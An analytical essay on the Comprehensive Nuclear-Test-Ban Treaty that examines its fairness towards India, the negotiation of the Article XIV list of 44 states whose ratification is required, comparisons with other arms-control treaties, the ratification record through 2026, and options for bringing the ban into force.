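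France and China fit the description of active testers better. Both stopped only after finishing the tests they most wanted. When China conducted its last test, on 29 July 1996, it announced that it would now observe a moratorium, according to the United Nations' *United States Calls on Disarmament Conference to Accept Draft Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1996). A state that chooses when to stop usually gives up less than one that has the date chosen for it. A country that has conducted one test also probably learns more from its next than a country that has conducted a thousand. So India probably gave up the most knowledge, although the active testers may have given up the most explosions.

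### Does the ban restrain the strong?

American officials argued that the ban would also stop the leading states from developing new kinds of weapon. John Holum, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the conference in 1996 that it would prevent advanced designs, including some with very small nuclear yields, and would support the trend towards smaller arsenals. Pakistan, which had not tested a nuclear weapon at the time, agreed that the treaty would help significantly to restrain further development, despite its "serious shortcomings".

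The technical evidence partly supports this claim. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, two physicists at the Natural Resources Defense Council, calculated that explosions of 100 to 200 tons would let designers study fusion and partly check new types of warhead, including the trigger for a thermonuclear bomb. A treaty with the Pentagon's limit would have permitted that work, but a zero-yield treaty does not. González Gálvez added that a country does not need tests to build a simple first bomb. The ban therefore mainly restricts sophisticated designs, which matter most to states with established programmes.

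But those states already have sophisticated designs and can spend heavily on maintaining them. The American stockpile stewardship programme began in 1994. JASON later described its purpose as maintaining an effective deterrent without underground tests, and warned that an ageing stockpile presented major new challenges. The programme preserves skill as well as hardware. *Stockpile Stewardship*, a critical account by the Los Alamos Study Group, says an earlier JASON review judged the programme partly on whether it would renew the weapons laboratories' scientific competence, but objects that the reviewers answered questions that were too narrow.

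Stewardship cannot fully replace testing, which is why American and Russian leaders reserved the right to withdraw if they lost confidence in a warhead. A commander would probably hesitate to rely on a radically new design that had never been exploded. For smaller changes, however, American designers can check their computer models against records of more than a thousand explosions, while a country with one test has very little to check a model against, however good its computers. The ban therefore restrains the strongest nuclear powers, but at a much higher level of weapons capability than any other state.

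### What China's acceptance proves

China signed the treaty after 45 tests, fewer than a twentieth of the American total. The Los Angeles Times (1996) reported that China was the last of the five declared nuclear powers to drop its objections. One argument is that if a state so far behind the United States could accept the ban, the number of past tests cannot matter as much as India claimed.

A zero-yield ban may even have suited China, since it denied the United States small explosions that China could not exploit as well. China's decision also shows that a state can feel secure without equalling the leading nuclear power, as long as it has enough weapons that it trusts. But 45 tests had given China a proven arsenal, and the NPT already recognised it as a nuclear-weapon state. India in 1996 had conducted only one explosion, which it called peaceful, and had no such recognition, so China's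 acceptance does not show that one test would have been enough for India.

India's later conduct fits this reading. In May 1998 India carried out a series of nuclear tests, as did Pakistan, and then declared a moratorium. It was evidently willing to stop, at least for a time, after far fewer tests than the United States or even China had conducted. That weakens any claim that a fair ban would have had to let everyone catch up. India also did roughly what France and China had done, testing what it wanted before it stopped.

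### Why an equal freeze can leave states unequal

The test ban is a freeze that applies only to future conduct. It has no equivalent of the timetable that brought both large and small chemical stockpiles to zero. If every state had obeyed the ban from the day it opened for signature, the United States would still have the results of 1,030 tests and India the results of one.

The advantage might fade slowly as warheads age and experienced designers retire. The nuclear-weapon states promised their laboratories money to prevent this. Any party may run the same kind of programme, but it is of little use to a state without tested weapons to maintain, and the NPT forbids most states from having nuclear weapons.

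The negotiators had no obvious way to even out the starting points within a test ban. Letting latecomers test until they caught up would have meant hundreds more explosions and several more advanced arsenals. Sharing the results of old tests would have spread bomb designs around the world. India proposed setting a date for eliminating the weapons themselves, the only remedy that would have made the knowledge from past tests matter less without giving it to anyone else. All five nuclear-weapon states rejected the proposal, because they would accept an equal rule only if it let them keep their weapons. France had explained at the start that it was negotiating "a treaty to prohibit nuclear tests, not a treaty to prohibit nuclear arms".

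## Why does the test-ban treaty name 44 states that must ratify?

Most treaties take effect once a certain number of states have ratified them, so a state that dislikes the terms can stay out without stopping the others. Under Article XIV of the test-ban treaty, all 44 named states must ratify before the ban binds anyone. The treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996 and takes effect 180 days after the last of the 44 ratifies, but no sooner than two years after it opened. India, which had already rejected the ban as unfair, is one of the 44.

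### The two tests for inclusion

Annex 2 lists the 44 by name. According to the text in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), each of them met two tests:

- It was a member of the Conference on Disarmament on 18 June 1996 and formally took part in that year's session.
- It appeared in the IAEA's list of countries with power reactors from April 1996, or in its list of countries with research reactors from December 1995.

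The 44 include Peru, Vietnam and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), but not New Zealand or Kazakhstan. New Zealand belonged to the conference but had no listed reactor. Kazakhstan had a power reactor and the main Soviet test site, but did not belong to the conference.

The first test's cut-off date brought in Israel, which joined the conference on 17 June, when it grew from 38 to 61 members. A cut-off two days earlier would have left Israel out. The requirement to have formally taken part excluded Iraq and Yugoslavia, which the conference had barred during the Yugoslav wars. According to UNIDIR, the United States did not want to let Saddam Hussein bargain over Iraq's ratification.

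The two criteria for choosing the 44 states were a polite way to include the eight that mattered most: the five nuclear-weapon states and India, Israel and Pakistan, which had stayed out of the NPT and either had nuclear weapons or were close to having them. Neither criterion mentions weapons, and the annex lists the states alphabetically, with Israel between Iran and Italy and Pakistan between Norway and Peru.

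The other 36 listed states had already renounced nuclear weapons, nearly all of them under the NPT. The report *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* points out that requiring such states to ratify before the ban takes effect therefore adds little. But any one of them can delay the ban by not ratifying, just as the United States can.

### The alternatives

Many governments wanted the treaty to take effect after a set number of ratifications, as in the CWC. Australia and Indonesia suggested 60, and Japan suggested 30. Supporters of this approach expected the treaty to take effect quickly and attract reluctant states later. Britain's ambassador, Michael Weston, objected that a number would not guarantee that any of the countries that mattered would join.

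The United States wanted the treaty to require ratification by at least the five nuclear-weapon states. It suggested a longer list, with a "waiver conference" two years after the treaty opened for signature. If the five had ratified by then, the ratifying states could bring the treaty into force without the rest. Mexico called this "multi-hostage taking" because each of the five would keep a veto. China called it political discrimination against the five.

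Australia and Mexico took as a model the 1967 treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone, which let each ratifying state waive the conditions for entry into force for itself. Other delegations replied that this would not suit a test ban that depended on a shared monitoring system. Austria proposed that the ratifying states decide together to apply the treaty provisionally. The United States feared that a provisional treaty would lack the legal force to make a suspected violator accept an inspection.

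In March 1996 Britain described the real targets more openly when it suggested naming the states on the IAEA's list that were "not under a legally binding treaty obligation not to manufacture or acquire nuclear weapons". Only the five nuclear-weapon states, India, Israel and Pakistan fitted that description. India and Israel objected to being singled out. Japan and South Africa feared that grouping those two and Pakistan with the five would seem to recognise them as nuclear powers. Egypt and other Arab states would accept nothing that might legitimise Israel's arsenal, and some of the five disliked sharing their special status.

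Israel said it could accept being listed among more than 40 states with nuclear technology. The longer list avoided singling out states as suspects, but it raised the number of states that could block the treaty from eight to 44.

### Who insisted on India, Israel and Pakistan

Johnson names Russia, Britain, Pakistan and Egypt as the most vocal supporters of the strict rule. China also wanted it. Pakistan did not want to give up testing while India remained free to test, and Egypt wanted to bind Israel. China hoped to restrain India, and Russia may have feared that China would not join without India. Britain saw the ban mainly as a way to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It apparently believed a strict rule would reassure Pakistan, which would then sign and leave India isolated.

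George Perkovich, an American expert on South Asia's nuclear politics, warned in early June that this would backfire. India was unlikely to sign, he wrote, so requiring it to do so was "self defeating". Britain was also wrong about Pakistan, which voted for the treaty in September but said it would not sign until its regional situation allowed. Of the four states Johnson names, only Britain is now on the list of ratifiers published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

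### India and the monitoring stations

Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks in 1996, put forward a complete draft on 28 May. It required ratification by 37 states that were to host either a main earthquake-monitoring station or a laboratory for analysing radioactive traces. The reasoning was that agreeing to host part of the monitoring system showed some commitment to the treaty. Ramaker later said he had meant the clause as a placeholder, but Russia said it was satisfied with the clause and called it final, and China and Pakistan quickly endorsed it.

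In the speech of 20 June in which she rejected the ban, Ghose also said that India would accept no wording that affected its "sovereign right to decide" whether to join, according to the Conference on Disarmament. The same day, Ramaker offered a compromise in stages:

- For the first five years, the treaty would wait for all the states that hosted the stations and laboratories.
- After that, 75 ratifications would be enough, and the treaty would start automatically unless a ratifying state asked for a conference.
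- The conference could start the treaty by a two-thirds majority, and any ratifying state that disagreed could postpone its own membership.

This would have protected Pakistan without stopping anyone else, because Pakistan could have ratified and then postponed its membership until India joined. India, Israel, Japan and the United States showed interest, but China, Russia, Pakistan and Britain rejected the plan. It was also complicated, arrived eight days before the deadline and still began with the list that India had denounced.

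On 26 June India withdrew its stations from the monitoring system. This would have taken India off the list if the conference had kept hosting a station as the criterion. At a meeting that evening, Weston reportedly said that India was "wriggling on the end of a hook", and Ghose replied to the effect that India was no longer a colony. Antonio de Icaza, the Mexican diplomat leading the discussion, asked each delegation whether it could accept the strict clause in the draft. Most seem to have thought he was asking whether their governments had ordered them to oppose it. Only India said it could not accept the clause, so it survived even though many delegations disliked it.

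President Clinton and the British prime minister, John Major, discussed the problem at a summit in Lyon, and Weston received instructions to be more flexible, but they came too late. On 28 June Ramaker replaced the list of 37 states with the present list of 44. India had been able to withdraw its stations, but it could not avoid the new criteria in the same way, because they were based on its having reactors and a seat at the conference on dates that had already passed.

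A softer rule may have been possible. A former American official recalled a message from Moscow proposing that the five conclude the treaty among themselves if the conference failed, which suggests that Russia could have accepted a treaty without the other three. China's ambassador called other disputes make-or-break issues, but never this one. However, the account of the Russian message rests on one person's memory. Ramaker did not know of it, and he believed that China and Russia would reject his whole draft if it lacked a strict rule.

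### From Geneva to the General Assembly

Clinton announced on 26 July that the United States would support the June text "without change", and an American speaker reminded the Conference on Disarmament of this a few days later. But in August the United States agreed to a change China wanted in the inspection rules. India was furious, because Ramaker had refused to reopen the text for India's proposals.

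On 8 August Ghose proposed that the treaty take effect after any 65 ratifications. An Indian delegate, Mr. Shah, later said that this would have copied the CWC's rule exactly and let the "flawed text" become a treaty in due course (United Nations, 1996). The offer suited India, which could have stayed out and kept its right to test, but it would also have let every other government have the ban it wanted.

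The other negotiators kept the list, and India carried out its threat to block the treaty. One objection was enough because the conference decides by consensus. India then also blocked a report on the negotiations, although Ramaker had already left the treaty text out of the report. Iran supported India, officially on procedural grounds.

On 22 August, moments before the last meeting closed, the Belgian ambassador asked the conference to issue the text as an official document. The president recorded a decision to do so before anyone objected. Within hours Australia asked the UN General Assembly, where India had no veto, to take up the treaty. Some non-aligned countries worried that this would weaken the conference's consensus rule, and said it should not set a precedent.

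On 10 September the General Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against. Cuba, Lebanon, Mauritius, Syria and Tanzania abstained, and another 19 members were absent. Ghose told the assembly that India would never sign and that the treaty would never enter into force while it contained Article XIV.

### Did the list coerce India?

India objected on grounds of consent. Ghose said in Geneva that it was unprecedented to deny a sovereign country its right of voluntary consent to a treaty, according to the United Nations (1996). Shah told the General Assembly that Article XIV was "contrary to all legal norms" and contained "an element of implied coercion".

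The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets general rules for treaties, gives this complaint little support. India never joined the convention, but the relevant rules largely restate customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined. Under Article 24, a treaty enters into force in whatever way it provides or the negotiating states agree, so those states may require ratification by any states they choose. If they agree on nothing, the treaty enters into force only when every negotiating state has consented to be bound, which would have given India a veto anyway.

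Under Articles 34 and 35 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligation for a state outside it without that state's consent. Even when the parties intend to create one, the outside state must expressly accept it in writing. India has not done so, and therefore has no duty under the CTBT to sign, ratify or stop testing. The negotiators recorded in their final report that Article XIV placed no legal obligation on any state outside the treaty. Ramaker also assured them that the article did not refer to action by the UN Security Council.

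Calling the requirement "unprecedented" was also an exaggeration. The NPT could not enter into force until three named states ratified it, and neither could the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned tests everywhere except underground. But in both cases the named states had helped design the treaty and wanted it. The CTBT's negotiators named India eight days after it said it could not accept the text. This was lawful but unusual, and India could fairly ask why they had done it.

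India's better argument was that the rule exposed it to political pressure. Refusing to join an ordinary treaty mainly affects the state that refuses, but a refusal by any of the 44 stops the treaty for everyone, so all the governments that want the ban have a reason to press that state to change its mind. Article XIV gives them an occasion to do so, because it let the states that had ratified call a conference, once three years had passed without entry into force, to decide by consensus how to speed up ratification. Weston's remark about the hook also suggests that at least one government meant to leave India little room to refuse.

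The same rule gives India more power than it would have had if the treaty had required only a set number of ratifications. By staying out, India can deny the United States, China and Pakistan a binding treaty, and it can ask for something in return for joining. Shah called this an "unwanted veto". Many governments would like such a power, but India can give it up only by ratifying the treaty it objects to, unless the other states find a lawful way round the rule. They cannot use the treaty's amendment procedure, which applies only after entry into force.

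India was also inconsistent about blocking conditions. It had earlier insisted that the treaty wait for a commitment to disarm within ten years. None of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states would have agreed to that, so the condition would have stopped the treaty as surely as the list of 44 states has. India apparently dropped it in August, when it proposed that the treaty take effect after 65 ratifications.

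The list of 44 states put pressure on India by making other countries' security depend on India's choice. But it did not coerce India in any legal sense, and India has lost no legal right by refusing.

### How other treaties start

The table compares the CTBT's rule with those of two earlier treaties and the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons altogether.

| Treaty | Opened for signature | Ratifications needed | States that could block it alone | Entered into force |
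|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | July 1968 | United Kingdom, Soviet Union, United States and any 40 others | 3 | March 1970 |
| CWC | January 1993 | Any 65 | None | April 1997 |
| CTBT | September 1996 | All 44 named states | 44 | Not in force |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | September 2017 | Any 50 | None | January 2021 |

The entry-into-force rules of the CWC and the 2017 treaty are the most equal, since Tuvalu's ratification counts for as much as America's. But under such rules a treaty can start without the states it most needs to bind, as the 2017 treaty did. The NPT's rule favoured three governments, but it required only their ratification and that of any 40 other states. Starting early did not bring everyone in. China and France did not join until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan never have. But a treaty that had waited for all five would probably never have started.

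### The deadline that moved the US Senate

An approaching start date can also persuade a reluctant state to join. In September 1996 the Clinton administration asked the Senate to postpone a vote on the CWC that it expected to lose. The convention was due to take effect 180 days after the 65th state ratified it, and Hungary became that state on 31 October. The convention would therefore take effect on 29 April 1997, whether or not the Senate approved it.

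If the United States missed that date, it would have no seat on the council and no Americans among the inspectors while the new organisation was being set up. Three years later, American companies would also lose the right to trade Schedule 2 chemicals with the convention's members. The administration pressed these arguments, and the Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April, five days before it took effect.

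The deadline explains why the Senate acted that week, but two other changes also helped the convention pass. The administration had accepted 28 conditions, including the ban on sending samples abroad, and Bob Dole, whose opposition had helped to stop the vote in 1996, had changed his mind. Russia, which had the largest stockpile, ratified in November, after the convention had taken effect without it.

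Because of Article XIV, the Senate cannot face the same pressure over the test ban. The treaty cannot enter into force until the United States ratifies it, so the United States does not risk losing a seat on the treaty's Executive Council by waiting. The same is true of China, Israel and the other states on the list.

### When the test ban would have started under the CWC's rule

Both treaties set a 180-day delay after the last required ratification and a minimum of two years after opening for signature, so they differ only in which ratifications they require. Suppose the CTBT had required any 65 states to ratify, as the CWC did. It could have entered into force on 24 September 1998 at the earliest, but far fewer than 65 states had ratified by then. The number reached 51 in October 1999 and 65 in about September 2000, so the treaty would have entered into force in about March 2001, roughly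 four and a half years after it opened for signature. The CWC took four years and three months.

Britain, France and Russia would have been bound from the first day, but the United States, China, India, Israel and Pakistan would not. Weston had warned of this. Even so, the ratifying states would have had a working organisation with the right to inspect their territory, and it would have made decisions without the other five.

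The date is only an estimate of what would have happened. Some governments might have ratified sooner if doing so had brought the treaty closer to taking effect, while others might have held back if ratifying had bound them before their rivals. The rule might not have changed the American decision. When the Senate rejected the test ban in October 1999, the treaty was still 14 ratifications short of 65, so no start date would have been approaching.

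### Seats on the test ban's council

Once the treaty is in force, a 51-member Executive Council will run its organisation. Every party has the right to serve, but Article II requires each region to fill at least a third of its seats with states chosen for their nuclear capabilities and at least one of three other criteria: how many monitoring facilities they host, their expertise in monitoring, and how much they pay towards the budget.

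| Region | Seats | Minimum chosen by capability |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10 | 4 |
| North America and Western Europe | 10 | 4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 9 | 3 |
| South-East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East | 8 | 3 |
| Eastern Europe | 7 | 3 |
| Middle East and South Asia | 7 | 3 |

These seats make up at least 20 of the 51, or 39 percent, almost exactly the share that the CWC normally reserves for countries with large chemical industries. One more seat in each region goes, in alphabetical order, to the state that has waited longest, so even the smallest party eventually gets a turn, which the CWC does not guarantee. The regions fill their remaining seats by rotation or election.

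The states with the most monitoring stations and the largest contributions have a reasonable claim to help run the system. Nuclear capability is harder to defend as a qualification, because the treaty was meant to avoid the NPT's privileges. If India, Israel and Pakistan joined, they would be strong candidates for the three capability seats in their region. Several Arab states objected to sharing that region with Israel, which was one reason some of them did not vote for the treaty.

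Each council member has one vote, and none has a veto. Most decisions of substance need 34 votes, but an on-site inspection needs 30, a figure the United States and China settled on in August 1996. An inspection therefore needs a majority, whereas a challenge inspection under the CWC goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it. A nuclear power could prevent an inspection of its test site if 21 other council members sided with it or were undecided.

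## What has the list of 44 done to the test ban since 1996?

By late 2026, 188 states had signed the test-ban treaty and 179 had ratified it, but it was still not in force for any of them. Tonga became the 179th to ratify on 7 July. Its ambassador to the UN said the Pacific had "felt the pain of nuclear testing" (Persico, 2026, *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle*). But Tonga is not one of the 44 states in Annex 2, so its ratification brought the treaty no closer to taking effect.

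None of the 44 states has ratified the test-ban treaty since Indonesia did in February 2012. *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025), from the Conference on Facilitating the Entry into Force of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, lists the ratification dates. Twenty-six of the 44 had ratified by early October 1999, and Indonesia was the last of ten more. Russia withdrew its ratification on 3 November 2023, which cut the total from 36 to 35.

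### Who is waiting for whom

The table shows why each of the nine missing states has not ratified. The reasons for all but Russia come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *CTBT At Fourteen* (2010). Some of these eight governments may have changed their views since then, but none has changed its status.

| State | Signed | Reason or condition | Waiting for |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Senate opponents doubted that anyone could verify the ban or maintain warheads without tests | Its own Senate |
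| China | Yes | Very likely to ratify after the United States | United States |
| Russia | Yes | Wants the same status as the United States | United States |
| India | No | Suggested that American ratification would restart its own process | United States, perhaps China |
| Pakistan | No | Has said it will sign once India does | India |
| Egypt | Yes | Links ratification to a comprehensive Middle East peace | Regional settlement |
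| Israel | Yes | Links ratification to a comprehensive Middle East peace | Regional settlement |
| Iran | Yes | Says the treaty falls short on disarmament; regional security also matters | Regional settlement, at least in part |
| North Korea | No | Still developing nuclear weapons | Perhaps a peace treaty with the United States and South Korea |

Four of the nine are therefore waiting for the United States, directly or through another country. If the Senate approved the treaty and all four then followed, as they have suggested they would, 40 of the 44 would have ratified. The treaty would still not be in force, because Egypt, Israel, Iran and North Korea have reasons for not ratifying that an American vote would not remove.

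Some of these conditions may also be excuses. India told the United Nations in the late 1990s that it would not be among the last few states holding up the treaty. It can keep that promise without joining as long as several other required states have not ratified.

### The Senate vote of October 1999

The United States was the first to sign the treaty, but under its constitution the president can ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the senators voting approve it. On 13 October 1999, the Senate voted 51 to 48 against the test ban, leaving it 19 votes short of the 67 needed from a full Senate.

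Both of the opponents' main arguments look weaker today. They said that other countries could cheat without being caught, but the monitoring network has since detected all six North Korean tests. This argument still has some force for very small explosions, which the network may miss. They also said that American warheads would become unreliable without testing, but in 2012 the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the country could keep its weapons safe and reliable without tests for the foreseeable future. It added that the United States could withdraw from the treaty if it ever found testing essential.

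No president has put the treaty to a vote again. Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but his administration put an arms reduction treaty with Russia first. In 2018 the first Trump administration announced that it would not seek ratification. Joe Biden formally reversed that policy, Kommersant notes, but nothing changed in practice.

Ten of the 44 states ratified the treaty after the Senate rejected it, but of these only Russia had nuclear weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that the Senate vote gave India and Pakistan a justification for not signing, though India had already announced three years earlier that it would never sign.

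### Russia's withdrawal in 2023

Russia ratified the test ban in June 2000, less than a year after the US Senate had rejected it. Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023 but remains a signatory. It said it wanted the same status as the United States, which had signed but never ratified.

The list of 44 encourages this kind of matching. A government that ratifies first may have to fight for the treaty at home and gets no binding promise from its rival. A government that waits loses nothing, and can truthfully say that the treaty could not have taken effect without the rival anyway.

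Because of the list, Russia also lost only its place in the count of ratifying states when it revoked its ratification in 2023. If the test ban had needed ratification by any 65 states, as the CWC did, it would probably have bound Russia from about March 2001. To leave, Russia would then have had to invoke the withdrawal clause and give up its right to request inspections and any seat on the Executive Council.

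States can match each other's decisions on ratification without a list, and sometimes this helps a treaty. Russia ratified the CWC in November 1997, about six months after the United States. China might have waited for the US Senate to approve the test ban whatever the rule for entry into force. Russia had accepted its unequal position on the test ban for 23 years, so the American failure to ratify does not explain why it withdrew its ratification in 2023, during its war in Ukraine and a wider breakdown in relations with Washington. Parity was probably more a justification for the withdrawal than a cause, but the list made that justification plausible.

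Russia's later behaviour suggests that it did not want to abandon the system altogether. In December 2023, a month after withdrawing its ratification, it completed the last of its 32 monitoring facilities. Only the United States has more. Robert Floyd, head of the CTBTO Preparatory Commission, told Kommersant that he had visited this last station in 2026 and that Russia was still sending its data to Vienna.

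### Testing "on an equal basis"

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In the podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, arms-control specialists Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out that this department does not test nuclear weapons, and that the Department of Energy already tests them in many ways without a nuclear explosion. Some people thought Trump meant nuclear explosions, and others thought he meant missile tests. His vice-president and defence secretary did not settle the question, and almost a year later the White House still had not.

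Vladimir Putin replied that Russia would test if the United States did, and ordered officials to prepare the Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya in case that happened. Both governments now appealed to equality. Russia had withdrawn its ratification to match the United States, which was now threatening to test to match Russia and China. But if Russia and China are not testing, as they insist, an equal basis would mean no American tests either.

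Resuming tests would probably harm the United States more than its rivals. Losey (2025) reported in *Experts* that specialists agreed other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. That would erode the lead the test ban has preserved for American designers.

In early 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very small nuclear test in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its former test site. China denied it. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), data from the treaty's monitoring network and other civilian seismic stations are inconclusive. The United States has also accused Russia of very small tests, which Russia denies. Nobody has independently confirmed either charge.

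The United States has meanwhile been improving its own ability to detect nuclear tests. On 30 September 2026 its nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to learn how to spot low-yield tests (NNSA, 2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, explains that the experiment imitated a decoupled test, in which the device explodes in a large underground space so that less of the shock passes into the surrounding rock. China allegedly conducts such tests in secret. Better detection would help to catch a real violation, but Kommersant points out that it could also allow Washington to accuse a rival on evidence from American sensors, and then to say that somebody else had started testing first.

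Daryl Kimball, the Arms Control Association's director, said in September that the Trump administration had taken no active steps in 2026 to resume explosive tests, though he believed the White House was still exploring its options. Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's representative to the international organisations in Vienna, told Kommersant on 15 November that it would be too optimistic to rule out a return to testing, and that Russia would respond if the United States or anyone else tested. Russia has also promised not to test as long as the United States abstains, according to *Rusia avertizează împotriva reluării testelor nucleare și anunță un posibil răspuns*, a report by the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV.

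A few days later Trump and Putin travelled to an economic summit in Shenzhen, where they were due to discuss nuclear arms control with Xi Jinping, according to Gândul's *Mesaj de forță înaintea summitului trilateral din Shenzhen*. While Trump was on his way, the American air force launched an unarmed intercontinental missile across the Pacific, which the test ban allows.

### What works without entry into force

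All the nuclear-armed states known to have tested have stopped, at least for now. Only North Korea has tested since 1998, most recently in 2017.

Most of these states rely on moratoria, national policies that a government can change at any time. In 2014, 104 states, including the five nuclear-weapon states, endorsed a statement that the moratorium had become "a de facto international norm" but that this norm was fragile without a treaty in force.

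The treaty's organisation also exists in a provisional form. In November 1996 the signatories set up the Preparatory Commission to build the monitoring system, so that it would be ready when the treaty took effect. All signatories are members, whether or not they have ratified, and they share the costs according to the United Nations scale. The budget for 2018 was 132 million dollars.

The treaty's monitoring network will have 337 stations and laboratories when complete. They detect shock waves in the ground, oceans and air, and test the air for radioactive material. More than 90 percent are now running. Growth has slowed, and the 307 certified by September 2025 were only ten more than in March 2019. China, Iran, Israel and the United States host facilities although they have never ratified the treaty.

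The designers wanted the monitoring system to detect an explosion equal to 1,000 tonnes of TNT. It can now detect one of 500 tonnes, about a thirtieth the size of the Hiroshima bomb, anywhere in the world. In some places it can detect smaller explosions, and it has recorded even the smallest of North Korea's tests.

The monitoring network's success has probably reduced the pressure to ratify. All 188 signatories can use its data, so the United States and China already receive one of the treaty's main benefits without ratifying. Some critics have called the American position politically and legally unsustainable because it relies on a system created by a treaty the United States will not ratify. But cutting off such states would deprive the network of important stations, and the United States pays a large share of the budget.

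### What has to wait

The network cannot settle every accusation. Floyd told Kommersant that it will become more sensitive over time but will never register explosions with yields close to zero, which the treaty also bans. For suspicious events below 500 tonnes, the treaty provides for consultations between the states concerned and, if those fail, an on-site inspection, which international inspectors cannot carry out until the treaty is in force.

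In the autumn of 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed an inspection in Namibia. They played the inspectors, the host government and the states that had asked for the inspection. The organisers hid evidence across the site but used no nuclear material. They had held similar exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. In Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*, Floyd said that final confirmation of a test must come from "what is found on the ground".

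Kimball blames the missing ratifications for the lack of inspections that could help settle the dispute over Lop Nur. He is right, but an easier rule for entry into force would not have been enough by itself, because inspectors could go to Lop Nur only if China had ratified, and the United States could request an inspection only if it had ratified too. An easier rule would have made more difference in Russia, whose ratification lasted 23 years. In that time, any party could have requested an inspection on Novaya Zemlya, subject to the Executive Council's approval.

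Governments could also build confidence without the treaty. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then the head of NNSA, suggested that the United States, Russia and China could observe each other's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors, to confirm that no chain reaction had occurred. Civil society groups had made a similar proposal in 2005, but some states called it premature at the time. This would not depend on the list of 44, but the three governments would have to let rivals into some of their most secret sites.

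The other missing element is a clear legal duty not to test. Floyd says signing already commits a state to the treaty's aims, so 188 countries have undertaken not to test. He relies on Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which forbids states that have signed or ratified a treaty to defeat its object and purpose before it takes effect. In 2016 the five nuclear-weapon states agreed that a nuclear explosion would defeat the object and purpose of the test-ban treaty.

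This duty is weaker than Floyd's statement suggests. A signatory can end it by making clear it will not join, and a state that has ratified owes it only if entry into force "is not unduly delayed". John Carlson, a former head of Australia's nuclear safeguards office, argues in the 2019 report *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* that time alone does not make a delay undue, since the monitoring system works and states still want the treaty. But he accepts that the United States might disagree. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention, partly because senators did not want a signature to bind the country without their consent. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed the test ban, so they do not have this duty.

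### Ways round the list

About every two years, the states that have ratified meet to discuss how to speed up the remaining ratifications. The 2025 draft declaration proposed fifteen measures, including seminars, a contact list and support for an annual day against nuclear tests. Carlson examined four bolder options that would put the whole treaty into effect without ratification by all 44 states.

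One way around the list of 44 is a new treaty with the same duties but an easier condition for entry into force. Another version is a short agreement in which states declare that the existing treaty now applies between them. A full new treaty would give governments a chance to reopen old disputes, and either version could need fresh approval from national parliaments. If only some of today's ratifiers joined, one monitoring system would operate under two sets of rules. Nuclear-armed states might also stay out. None of the nine has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which also bans testing.

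The treaty's own amendment procedure is not yet available, although amending the list looks like a simpler option. States got round a similar problem with the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1994, when they changed its rules on seabed mining through a separate agreement before the convention took effect. That precedent is less useful politically because the change was meant to satisfy industrial countries that had refused to join, whereas an amendment to the test ban would go ahead without the countries that had refused.

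Under a waiver, the ratifying states would declare that they no longer insist on ratification by all 44 listed states. Carlson argues that this would impose nothing on anyone else. If all the ratifiers then held conferences and elected a council as though the treaty were in force, he writes, "the law will follow the facts". This is legally difficult because the negotiators considered a waiver clause in 1996 and rejected it, and because the regular conferences may only decide how to "accelerate the ratification process", which is not obviously the same as doing without some ratifications. Every ratifying state would also have to agree to the waiver, because none of them consented to a treaty that enters into force without the full list.

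Carlson thought it highly unlikely that the ratifiers would start without the United States, given its importance to the treaty and to the budget. Russia's withdrawal has since made a waiver less attractive, because it would now bind only two of the five nuclear-weapon states, Britain and France, instead of three as in 2019. Nobody knows whether starting without the others would push them to join or relieve them of pressure to do so. A waiver would be easiest to defend if a single country, such as North Korea, were the only one that hadn't ratified.

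Provisional application would temporarily make the treaty legally binding before it formally enters into force. It has good precedents, including the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which governments applied provisionally for 47 years. But the test ban has no clause allowing it, so the "negotiating States" would have to agree. Carlson takes these to be all the states that took part in adopting the treaty at the General Assembly, so a new Assembly resolution would be the natural way to get their agreement. Applying the whole treaty would also mean creating the council and allowing inspections, and some governments have already said they dislike the idea.

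A more modest version would apply only Article I, the ban on explosions, to states that volunteer. It would need no council or extra budget and would not change other states' obligations. Carlson thought this could build pressure on the states whose ratifications were still needed, and hoped in 2019 that France, Russia and Britain would take part. Without nuclear-armed volunteers it would add little, because the NPT already binds nearly all the other ratifiers. If few states volunteered, critics could say that support for the ban was weaker than it looked.

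Carlson also considered a binding UN Security Council resolution against all testing. It would cover every state, including those that have not signed the treaty, but any of the five permanent members could veto it. In 2016 critics in Washington attacked even a non-binding resolution as an attempt to bypass the Senate.

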